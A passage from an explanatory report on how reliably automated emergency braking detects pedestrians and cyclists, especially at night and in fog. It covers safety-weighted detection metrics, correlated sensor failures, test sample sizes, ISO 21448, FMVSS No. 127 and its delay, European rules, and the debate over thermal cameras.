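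The estimate also assumes that successive misses are independent. Salay and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses such a vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If one in a hundred stopped vehicles were of that kind, the failure rate would be about 1%, a hundred times the estimate.

### Misses before the last safe braking point

A direct measure of reliability would be whether the car detects a person while it still has room to stop. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) came close to this with single images in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. They put the stopping distance at 22 m for a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road. They then tested 44 detectors on CityPersons, a set of European street images, with separate scores for people in plain view who appeared nearer than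 22 m and those who appeared farther away.

The usual test mostly measures performance on the farther group, which had 1,269 people, compared with 348 in the nearby group. The network design that ranked second of four on the usual score ranked last for nearby people when only false positives far from any real pedestrian were counted. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed at least one nearby person when the confidence threshold was lowered to 0.01. Reaching the lowest possible miss rate for nearby people also produced at least 0.48 of these stray false positives per image. The test images were clear, without fog or darkness.

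A single detection before the braking point may not be enough, because the software also needs a track. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) counts a pedestrian as tracked only if tracking starts within the first half second and then continues unbroken for one full second under the same identity. An encounter could count as a success if the car has such a track before the last safe braking point. This is a strict test for fast cars and short ranges, since a car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 m in that second.

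### Counting dangerous misses more heavily

Several groups have proposed scores that give more weight to people in danger. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) weight each object by its distance, direction and relative speed in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022). Their safety-weighted recall is

R = Σ_found κ′ / Σ_all κ

where κ is the weight from an object's true position and movement, and κ′ is the weight from the detector's estimate of them. Suppose one person in the car's path has a weight of 0.9 and four on the pavement have 0.1 each. A detector that misses only the person in the path has an ordinary recall of 80% but a weighted recall of 31%. If it misses one of the others instead, the weighted recall is 92%. When Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, the best by the usual ranking were often not the best by theirs.

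*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) goes further by accounting for how severe a collision would be. In one of its scenes, a detector finds five of nine road users without a false positive, so precision is 100% and recall 56%. The safety score is zero because one of the missed road users is a cyclist, and hitting them would probably be fatal. A zero is appropriate for such a serious miss, but a detector that misses three such cyclists also scores zero, so the score cannot show whether a weak detector is improving.

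The weights depend on predictions about movement. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, criticise earlier scores that assume everyone keeps the same speed and heading, since a child on the pavement may turn and run. They calculate every position that the car and the pedestrian could reach, and take the earliest time the two could meet. This measure rated a pedestrian right beside a slow-moving car as uncritical, so the team added distance to the weight.

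They also used the weights in training, with the penalty

L = −α·(1 − p)^(2−κ)·log p

for a pedestrian whom the network scores at p, where α is a constant. The team reports fewer misses of pedestrians in danger and no loss for the rest. But the formula puts its extra weight in an odd place. Raising κ from 0 to 1 multiplies the penalty by ten for someone already scored at 0.9, and by only 1.1 for someone scored at 0.1, whom the detector has all but missed.

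Simple cut-offs also leave out some pedestrians the car needs to stop for. Feifel and colleagues judge a pedestrian's distance by their height in the image, assuming an adult 1.7 m tall. A child 1.1 m tall therefore counts as nearby only within about 14 m, although the car still needs 22 m to stop.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance which misses are harmless. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that an error with no effect on driving, such as one missed frame in 60, should not count as a failure. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) keep frames that look harmless, because automated vehicles have had fatal crashes in situations that people would not have thought critical. Their caution makes sense for a final safety claim, but for choosing between two detectors, a weighted score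 is still more useful than one that counts everyone equally.

Another option is to score what happens at the end of an encounter. *HABIT* (2025), a simulation benchmark, estimates the chance of a serious injury from the impact speed v in metres per second:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288·v))

This gives 17% at 20 km/h and 51% at 40 km/h, so a late detection that halves the speed gets credit. It gives 4% for a stationary car, so it is unreliable at very low speeds. *HABIT* separately counts how often the car brakes when no pedestrian crosses, which stops a developer from improving the injury score by making the car brake for everything.

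### When both sensors fail together

The arithmetic for frames also applies to sensors. If a visible camera misses 5% of people, a thermal camera misses 10%, and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of encounters. But suppose 2% of encounters happen in fog so dense that neither camera can detect anyone. The joint miss rate is then at least 2%, however well the cameras perform the rest of the time. If the 5% and 10% already include those foggy encounters, and misses are independent outside the fog, the joint miss rate is about 2.2%, more than four times the 0.5% calculated above.

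A third sensor helps only if the same condition leaves it working. The table lists plausible common causes and their likely effects.

| Condition | Visible camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog with large droplets | Loses contrast | Loses contrast | Hardly affected |
| Low sun after a hot day | Dazzled | Person may be as warm as the wall behind | Unaffected |
| Heavy rain | Drops distort the picture | Wet clothes match the background | Water film bends the beam |
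| Slush over the front of the car | Blocked unless the wipers clear it | Blocked | Weakened |
| Person half hidden by a parked van | Sees part of a body | Sees part of a body | Echo merges with the van's |
| Knock to the bumper | Usually unaffected | Points the wrong way | Points the wrong way |

Radar looks like the best insurance against fog, unless the software waits for a camera to confirm each echo.

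Some common causes lie in the electronics. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, frozen or delayed frames corrupt the data before fusion begins, and a calibration error can shift one sensor's view while every sensor still appears to work normally. Reweighting the sensors doesn't correct this shift. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that sensors that work on different physical principles reduce the effect of common causes but cannot remove it, so a risk estimate has to model how the failures depend on each other.

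Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for two channels that each fail with probability p, where ρ is the correlation between their failures:

P_both ≈ ρ·p + p²

If each channel fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and the failures are uncorrelated, both fail together once in a million encounters. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to about 11 in a million. At that correlation, a second channel can reduce failures by a factor of 100 at most, however rarely each channel fails.

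Measured correlations were far higher. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when the two shared training data and 0.57 to 0.66 when they did not. Using different network designs barely changed the correlation. Showing the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced it further but not nearly enough. These are toy tasks, and a camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so the numbers don't apply directly to cars. But they show that a developer has to measure independence rather than assume it.

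### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose a car fails in a share p of encounters. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−p·n) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Under the statistical rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, and more if any occur.

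| Failures observed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

The same rule shows that a perfect score on a small test proves little. If a detector finds all 348 nearby people in CityPersons, we can conclude only that its miss rate on such images is probably below 0.9%. AAA's Camry avoided the dummy in all ten of its night runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

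The encounters also have to be independent and typical of real traffic. Thirty thousand passes of the same dummy on the same night mostly repeat one encounter. If engineers change the detector halfway through, the earlier runs count as evidence only as far as the new version behaves like the old one. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a driverless fleet that met a million people in its path each year would still fail to respond to 100 of them, so the target is not especially strict.

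Gottschalk and colleagues applied this reasoning to road deaths. Germany had about one death per 250 million km in 2019. They asked how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception supports driving at least ten times as safely. Their best-case estimate was 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them by hand would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Several inputs are rough guesses, as the team says, but even if the estimate were 1,000 times too high, 1.5 billion images would still be needed.

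Two independent channels would reduce the 1.5 trillion to 52 million, because each could meet a much looser target. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels raises that to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy does much more to make a car safer than to make its safety easier to prove.

### Finding cyclists in fog

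Random driving produces very few encounters with pedestrians and cyclists in poor visibility. Suppose a cyclist crosses a test car's path once every 100 km, 10% of these encounters happen in the dark, and 1% of those happen in fog. The car then drives 100,000 km for each encounter with a cyclist in dark and fog. Collecting 30,000 such encounters would take 3 billion km of driving, or 60 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 km a year.

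Together, cars already sold cover such distances in much less time. But a car doesn't record that it missed a cyclist unless something else reveals the miss, such as the driver braking hard or the detector finding the cyclist a second later.

Testers can instead choose the scenarios and weight the results by how common each one is. If w_k is the share of encounters under condition k and f_k the failure rate there, the overall rate is

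F = Σ w_k·f_k

In the example, dark and foggy encounters make up 0.1% of the total. A failure rate of 5% in them would add 0.005% to F, half of a budget of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes only 60 encounters without a failure, which a team could stage. But a car could meet this budget and still fail to respond to one cyclist in twenty in fog. An average over all traffic can hide such a high failure rate, so developers need to either set a separate limit for each dangerous condition or keep the car out of it.

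Weather chambers let a team repeat an encounter in fog of known density and change one thing at a time, such as the cyclist's clothing. They are well suited to measuring how detection distance shrinks with visibility. But chambers are short, and the tests described earlier reached only 25 m. Those tests also used finer droplets than those in sea fog.

Simulation has no such limits and can run 30,000 encounters cheaply. But the results apply only to the simulated camera, and if the simulated fog is too clean, they will overstate how well the detector works. A sensible check is to stage the same few dozen encounters in a chamber, on a track and in simulation. If the detection distances agree, the simulation can be trusted to some extent for similar cases in between. It still can't include dangers that nobody thought to program, and reflective clothing was probably one of these until recently.

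### Hazards without a fault

Traditional car safety engineering deals with parts that break and software that departs from its design, which are covered by ISO 26262. A detector can miss a cyclist in fog without either kind of fault. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the international standard for this kind of hazard. It covers emergency braking and all levels of automated driving, and explicitly includes weaknesses of machine learning.

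ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of weakness. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what engineers designed the system to do, such as Uber's failure to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, and *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) gives the range of a sensor as an example.

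Such a weakness stays harmless until a triggering condition activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a car whose radar has a narrow field of view. The radar works well on a straight road, but on a bend a slower vehicle ahead stays outside its view for too long, so the car detects it late. If the clothing caused the Honda Accord's failures in AAA's tests, they fit the same pattern. The triggering condition would be reflective material lit by headlights at night, and the failures could have happened without any part of the car being broken.

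Under the standard, developers search for possible weaknesses and triggering conditions and judge whether the car's response to each is acceptable. If a response isn't acceptable, they can improve the system, restrict where it may operate, or have it hand control to the driver. They then test the known dangerous scenarios, estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones, and keep monitoring the cars after sale. The methods ISO names include track tests, simulation, long-term driving and deliberately introducing triggering conditions.

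*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to evaluate known risks explicitly and show by statistical testing that unknown ones are small enough. They must also allow for links between a scenario and its triggering condition. In the cyclist example, the 1% has to be the share of encounters in the dark that happen in fog. If fog often forms before dawn, when some people cycle to work, using the share of fog over the whole day could make the estimate of these encounters several times too low.

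Critics find the standard vague where developers most need help. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for working out how many dangerous scenarios exist or how often they occur. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds some of its key definitions circular, because "hazard" and "triggering condition" are both defined using "hazardous behaviour", which is not defined independently of them. ISO published the standard four years before ADAC found that nearly all of the six cars it tested had trouble with reflective clothing, so the standard evidently does not guarantee that carmakers find and fix such problems before sale.

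It also leaves open how safe a system must be. ISO's 2021 draft gives an example of an acceptance criterion, "one accident per X km", derived from traffic statistics, but the developer has to choose X. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

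## What do the rules demand at night, and does meeting them take a thermal camera?

American law does not yet require new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians, by day or at night. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is meant to change that for new cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds). Carmakers can use any sensors that get the car through the standard's tests.

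### The pedestrian tests

According to NHTSA's (2024) reply to carmakers who asked for changes, a car must warn the driver and brake automatically for a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. On the test track, it must also avoid a dummy in a set of fixed scenarios, each covering speeds from 10 km/h up to the top speed in the table. The last column gives the distance at which a car at that top speed must respond, assuming the half-second delay used earlier and braking at 7 m/s².

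| Scenario | Top speed | Light | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across from the right | 60 km/h | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | 28 m |
| Adult runs across from the left | 60 km/h | Day | 28 m |
| Child runs out from behind parked cars | 50 km/h | Day | 21 m |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 55 km/h | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | 24 m |
| Adult walks ahead, away from the car | 65 km/h | Day; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | 28 m |

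"Dark" means at most 0.2 lux of ambient light, so nearly all the light comes from the headlights. AAA's night tests also relied on low beams, but were run at 40 km/h. A car braking from 60 km/h needs 2.25 times the distance it needs from 40 km/h.

In the walking-adult test, the software has to predict where the person will go as well as detect them. A car at 60 km/h covers the last 28 m in 1.7 seconds, and in that time someone walking at 5 km/h moves 2.3 m. If the dummy is due to meet the middle of a car 1.8 m wide, it is still about 1.4 m outside the car's path when the software has to act, so a system that waits until the dummy is in front of the car will hit it.

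Even the shortest low-beam range in the IIHS tests, 38 m, covers all of these distances.

### No contact

A car fails if it touches the dummy at all. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main American carmakers' association, and several manufacturers wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. They also suggested that a car should pass if it succeeded in, say, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests.

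Allowing contact at 10 km/h would have given carmakers little extra time before braking. At 7 m/s², a car needs only 0.55 m to brake from 10 km/h to a standstill, and at an approach speed of 60 km/h it covers that distance in 0.03 seconds, about one camera frame. The Alliance pointed to NHTSA research in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car approaching at 40 km/h that would have stopped just short of the dummy hits it at about 17 km/h if it brakes 0.15 seconds late. Carmakers therefore have to make their systems brake earlier than necessary, with or without the allowance, which leaves less time to rule out a false alarm.

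The proposal for repeat runs would have weakened the test much more. A car that hits the dummy in three runs out of ten would still avoid it in at least five of seven runs about 65% of the time, but in all seven only 8% of the time. The carmakers do have a point about chance failures, because NHTSA sets no limit on how many runs it may make with one car, and even a car that avoids the dummy in 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without contact.

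The standard also includes two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. The plate returns a strong radar echo. In the other, the car passes between two parked vehicles. Automatic braking must not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration in either test.

These tests should expose a crude system that brakes for any strong echo, but they provide almost no evidence of how often a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there. Neither includes a shadow, a statue or someone waiting at the kerb. The two tests also cover only a few hundred metres, whereas by the rule of three it takes 30,000 km of typical driving without a false alarm to show that a car brakes falsely less than once in 10,000 km.

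### What the tests leave out

The standard has no test with a cyclist, so a car could comply without responding to bicycles. In the United States, 52% of cyclist deaths happen in the dark.

NHTSA runs the tests in dry, clear weather, so they don't cover rain, fog or falling snow. They also avoid driving toward a low sun. The adult dummy wears a dark shirt and trousers, which makes sense for a night test, but a car that passes can still hit someone in reflective work clothes. Some cars did hit reflective clothing targets in tests by AAA, IIHS and ADAC. The tests use a child dummy only in daylight.

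The standard requires no braking for pedestrians above 73 km/h, so it doesn't cover fast driving on unlit roads, where detecting people beyond the low beams matters most.

It's less clear what the standard requires of a car in fog at 50 km/h. The general duty to have a working system isn't limited to the test conditions. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define what "operate" means, but NHTSA replied that the existing definition of automatic emergency braking was enough. It's therefore uncertain how NHTSA would treat a car that passes every test but does nothing for a pedestrian in fog.

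One requirement does bear on bad weather. The car must detect when an obstructed sensor leaves its braking below the standard and show the driver a warning light. The wording fits mud or packed snow on a lens well, but it fits fog less well because fog obstructs the view without touching the sensor. In 2024 NHTSA rejected the carmakers' request for a procedure to test this function. Its November 2026 proposal would add a test procedure for malfunctions, which could make the requirement easier to enforce.

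### How Europe differs

UN Regulation 152 is the corresponding standard in the European Union and many other countries. It covers cyclists as well as pedestrians, and European law has applied those parts to all new cars since July 2026. However, its performance requirements are for daylight of at least 2,000 lux. At higher test speeds, a car only has to reduce the force of the impact, and it can fail a test run and still pass overall.

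Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but a poor one can hurt sales. Its tests add pedestrians in the dark and many more situations with cyclists, including riders who cross from behind an obstruction and riders in the path of a turning car.

| | FMVSS No. 127 | UN Regulation 152 | Euro NCAP tests used until 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in the dark | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyclists | No | By day | By day |
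| Top test speed for a crossing pedestrian | 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| If the car slows but still hits the dummy | Fails | Can pass at higher speeds | Can earn some of the points |

Euro NCAP introduced a new rating scheme in 2026, which the table does not cover.

The American standard is, on paper, the strictest of the three for pedestrians at night, but it is the weakest for cyclists. None of the three requires a car to stop for a cyclist on a dark road.

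US consumer ratings also cover pedestrian safety. In September 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced that 102 models had met new criteria for pedestrian protection. Those tests measure how badly the bonnet and bumper injure someone the car has already hit. NHTSA evaluates pedestrian braking separately, so meeting the new criteria doesn't show that a car can detect people in the dark.

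### A deadline under dispute

Congress ordered the rule in a 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA proposed it in June 2023. The final version gave most carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply, a year later than proposed, and small manufacturers until September 2030. NHTSA estimated that each year the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen more than 24,000 injuries.

In June 2024, the Alliance and several manufacturers petitioned for changes. NHTSA responded that November by clarifying some details of the warnings and correcting the test with the hidden child, but it kept the speeds, the no-contact requirement and the deadline. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the response "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

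The Alliance went to the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. Three days later the new Trump administration ordered agencies to review recent rules, and NHTSA postponed the start of its November amendments to 20 March. The Department of Transportation asked the court to pause the case, the carmakers did not object, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. None of this changed the 2029 deadline, as Harris and colleagues point out. In March 2026 the department told the court it was preparing to extend the deadline by two years, to give carmakers "more time to achieve challenging aspects of the standard".

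NHTSA published a proposal on 24 November 2026 to delay its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives the proposed dates as September 2031 for large carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. The public has 60 days to comment after formal publication, so the old dates still stand for now. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and on whether carmakers can meet the standard at all, which suggests that it may reconsider more than the date.

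The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". As evidence, the announcement cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It gives no pass rates and does not separate pedestrian tests from tests with a vehicle ahead. Its description would fit both a car that touches the dummy once in ten runs at 60 km/h, which might need only better software, and a car that never brakes for the dummy, which might need new sensors.

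Two years earlier, the same agency had described the opposite trend. It cited IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. 10% of 2023 models avoided it in every run, compared with 56% of 2024 models. Both statements can be true, because a stationary vehicle is a much easier target than a person in dark clothes.

In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) objects to the delay on behalf of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers. She argues that the 2024 rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply and that about 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. She also finds it odd that the government is delaying the rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

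The 90% figure is the weakest part of this case. Most of those systems stem from a voluntary pledge that 20 carmakers made in 2016. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that a car could satisfy the pledge by slowing by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. The target was another vehicle, and the pledge did not cover pedestrians or darkness. A car can therefore meet it and still fall far short of the federal standard, although IIHS notes that many current models do far better than the pledge requires.

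Her comparison with driverless cars is stronger. A company that runs driverless cars has to show that they can detect pedestrians at night, and the standard requires much less. But robotaxis carry far more expensive sensors, so their performance doesn't prove that a cheap car can do the same by 2029.

Even if the delay is justified, it will mean fewer lives saved. If each year's new cars would eventually save the 362 lives in NHTSA's estimate, a two-year delay would mean about 720 more deaths. The real number is probably lower, because carmakers will keep improving their systems in the meantime and part of the total comes from collisions between vehicles. A compromise would keep the 2029 date for the daytime tests and the lower-speed night tests, and allow more time for the rest. NHTSA's original proposal similarly set an earlier date for the easier pedestrian requirements.

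### The case for a thermal camera

Thermal cameras don't need light, so they are an obvious remedy if cars struggle in the dark. The thermal camera maker Teledyne FLIR and the test company VSI Labs ran the standard's pedestrian scenarios with several 2024 production cars and a research car that combined a thermal camera with other sensors. According to Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, every car passed the daytime tests, but only the research car passed all the night tests.

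The result is believable because thermal cameras found people equally well in daylight and darkness in the field trials described earlier, and a sensor with its own view of the road gives the software more time to confirm a detection. People often criticize these cameras for their low resolution, but a person 28 m away is still just over 40 pixels tall in the 640-pixel-wide thermal image used as an example earlier, so resolution is not an obstacle at the distances in the standard.

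Still, Teledyne FLIR goes too far in calling thermal cameras "essential" for detecting pedestrians at night. The company sells them, and its comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The research car was built to pass these tests. The production cars were on sale five years before the deadline, and their makers didn't have to tune them to meet it yet. The cars also differed in software, brakes and headlights. A more convincing experiment would run the research car again, first with the thermal camera switched off, then with better headlights instead.

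The dummy also favoured the thermal camera. FLIR and VSI Labs used a heated one, which was reasonable because a dummy at air temperature would be nearly invisible in a thermal image, unlike a real person. But a uniformly warm figure on a cool track is close to the best case, and doesn't represent someone in a thick wet coat or in front of a wall that has been in the sun all day.

Heating also matters for the official test, because NHTSA specifies the dummy's size, colours, radar echo and leg movements but not its temperature. A carmaker could pay for a thermal camera and get little help from it in passing, since an unheated dummy gives off no more heat than its surroundings. A fused detector trained on warm people might even reject a cold dummy that its visible camera shows clearly, as happened with the people behind glass in ROTX-MP. FLIR recommends heated dummies for future tests with thermal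 cameras. Whether or not one accepts the rest of its argument, this request is reasonable, because a standard that leaves the choice of sensor open should use a target that every sensor can detect.

FLIR also says that its cameras see through "most fog", but its own modelled ranges, discussed earlier, show almost no advantage in dense fog.

### The case that cars can pass without one

One car has already passed the tests with ordinary sensors. NHTSA tested five production vehicles in 2023, and FLIR acknowledges in its own report that the smallest and lightest passed every test. The other four each failed at least two scenarios. NHTSA says the car that passed cost less than the average new car and was not designed to meet the standard, which suggests that compliance does not require costly new equipment.

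The Alliance replies that even this car did not avoid contact in every run of the hardest test. That test involved a vehicle ahead rather than a pedestrian, so the objection applies to the standard as a whole but not to thermal cameras. A better objection is that a few runs with one car can't show how reliably it would pass. They do show that passing is physically possible without a thermal camera, which is enough to counter the claim that one is "essential". The results for the Toyota Camry and Subaru Forester in the AAA and IIHS tests suggest the same, though at lower speed.

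FLIR suggests that heavier vehicles will have more trouble meeting the standard with today's sensors, and that earlier detection would help them stop. Weight probably matters less than this implies, because a heavier vehicle also presses harder on its tyres, so with adequate brakes it can slow at much the same rate. NHTSA checked this against ordinary brake tests, looking at heavy vehicles in particular, and found that nearly all cars stop considerably faster than the law requires. Large pickups may still have more trouble for other reasons, such as their tyres or slower brake response.

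Price is another drawback of thermal cameras, because their lenses and mounting add to the cost of the sensor. A carmaker that already fits a visible-light camera and a radar can often improve either for less. A more sensitive image sensor or more night images in the training data would help, and a radar with finer angular resolution might too, all without a new opening in the bodywork.

Better headlights help both the driver and the camera. Adaptive high beams light the road far ahead while dimming the light that reaches oncoming drivers, and they should help most on the faster roads that the standard leaves out. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards* announced in October 2026 that the agency would revise its lighting rules, with glare as one of the main concerns. The new rules would slightly weaken the case for thermal cameras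 if they make adaptive beams easier to sell, but if they only limit brightness, visible-light cameras will receive less light.

All of these improvements depend on reflected signals, and headlights don't help a camera that an oncoming car has dazzled. A thermal camera can still help there because it senses the heat a person emits. It could also detect a person at 100 m or more on an unlit road, well beyond the average low beam. That range would matter to a car travelling at 100 km/h, but it makes no difference in a test that ends at 65 km/h. The standard as written therefore gives carmakers little reason to pay for long range in the dark, which is a thermal camera's main strength.

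### Who uses them now?

Robotaxi developers differ on whether to use thermal cameras. Zoox's purpose-built vehicle has long-wave infrared (thermal) cameras alongside visible cameras, radar and lidar. Waymo's sixth-generation system, presented in August 2024, has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, but no thermal camera. Both companies use lidar, which supplies its own light and can measure a person's shape and distance in the dark. A thermal camera therefore adds less to these vehicles than to a car with only a visible camera and a radar. It can still help the software tell a person from an object of similar shape, as can a visible camera if there is enough light.

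On ordinary cars, thermal cameras have mostly been an expensive option. Audi, BMW and Cadillac have all sold night-vision systems that show the driver a thermal picture and highlight people in it. These systems leave braking to the driver unless the carmaker also connects them to automatic emergency braking, so a car with night vision does not necessarily stop any better for a pedestrian in the dark. Tesla, at the other extreme, uses only visible-light cameras.
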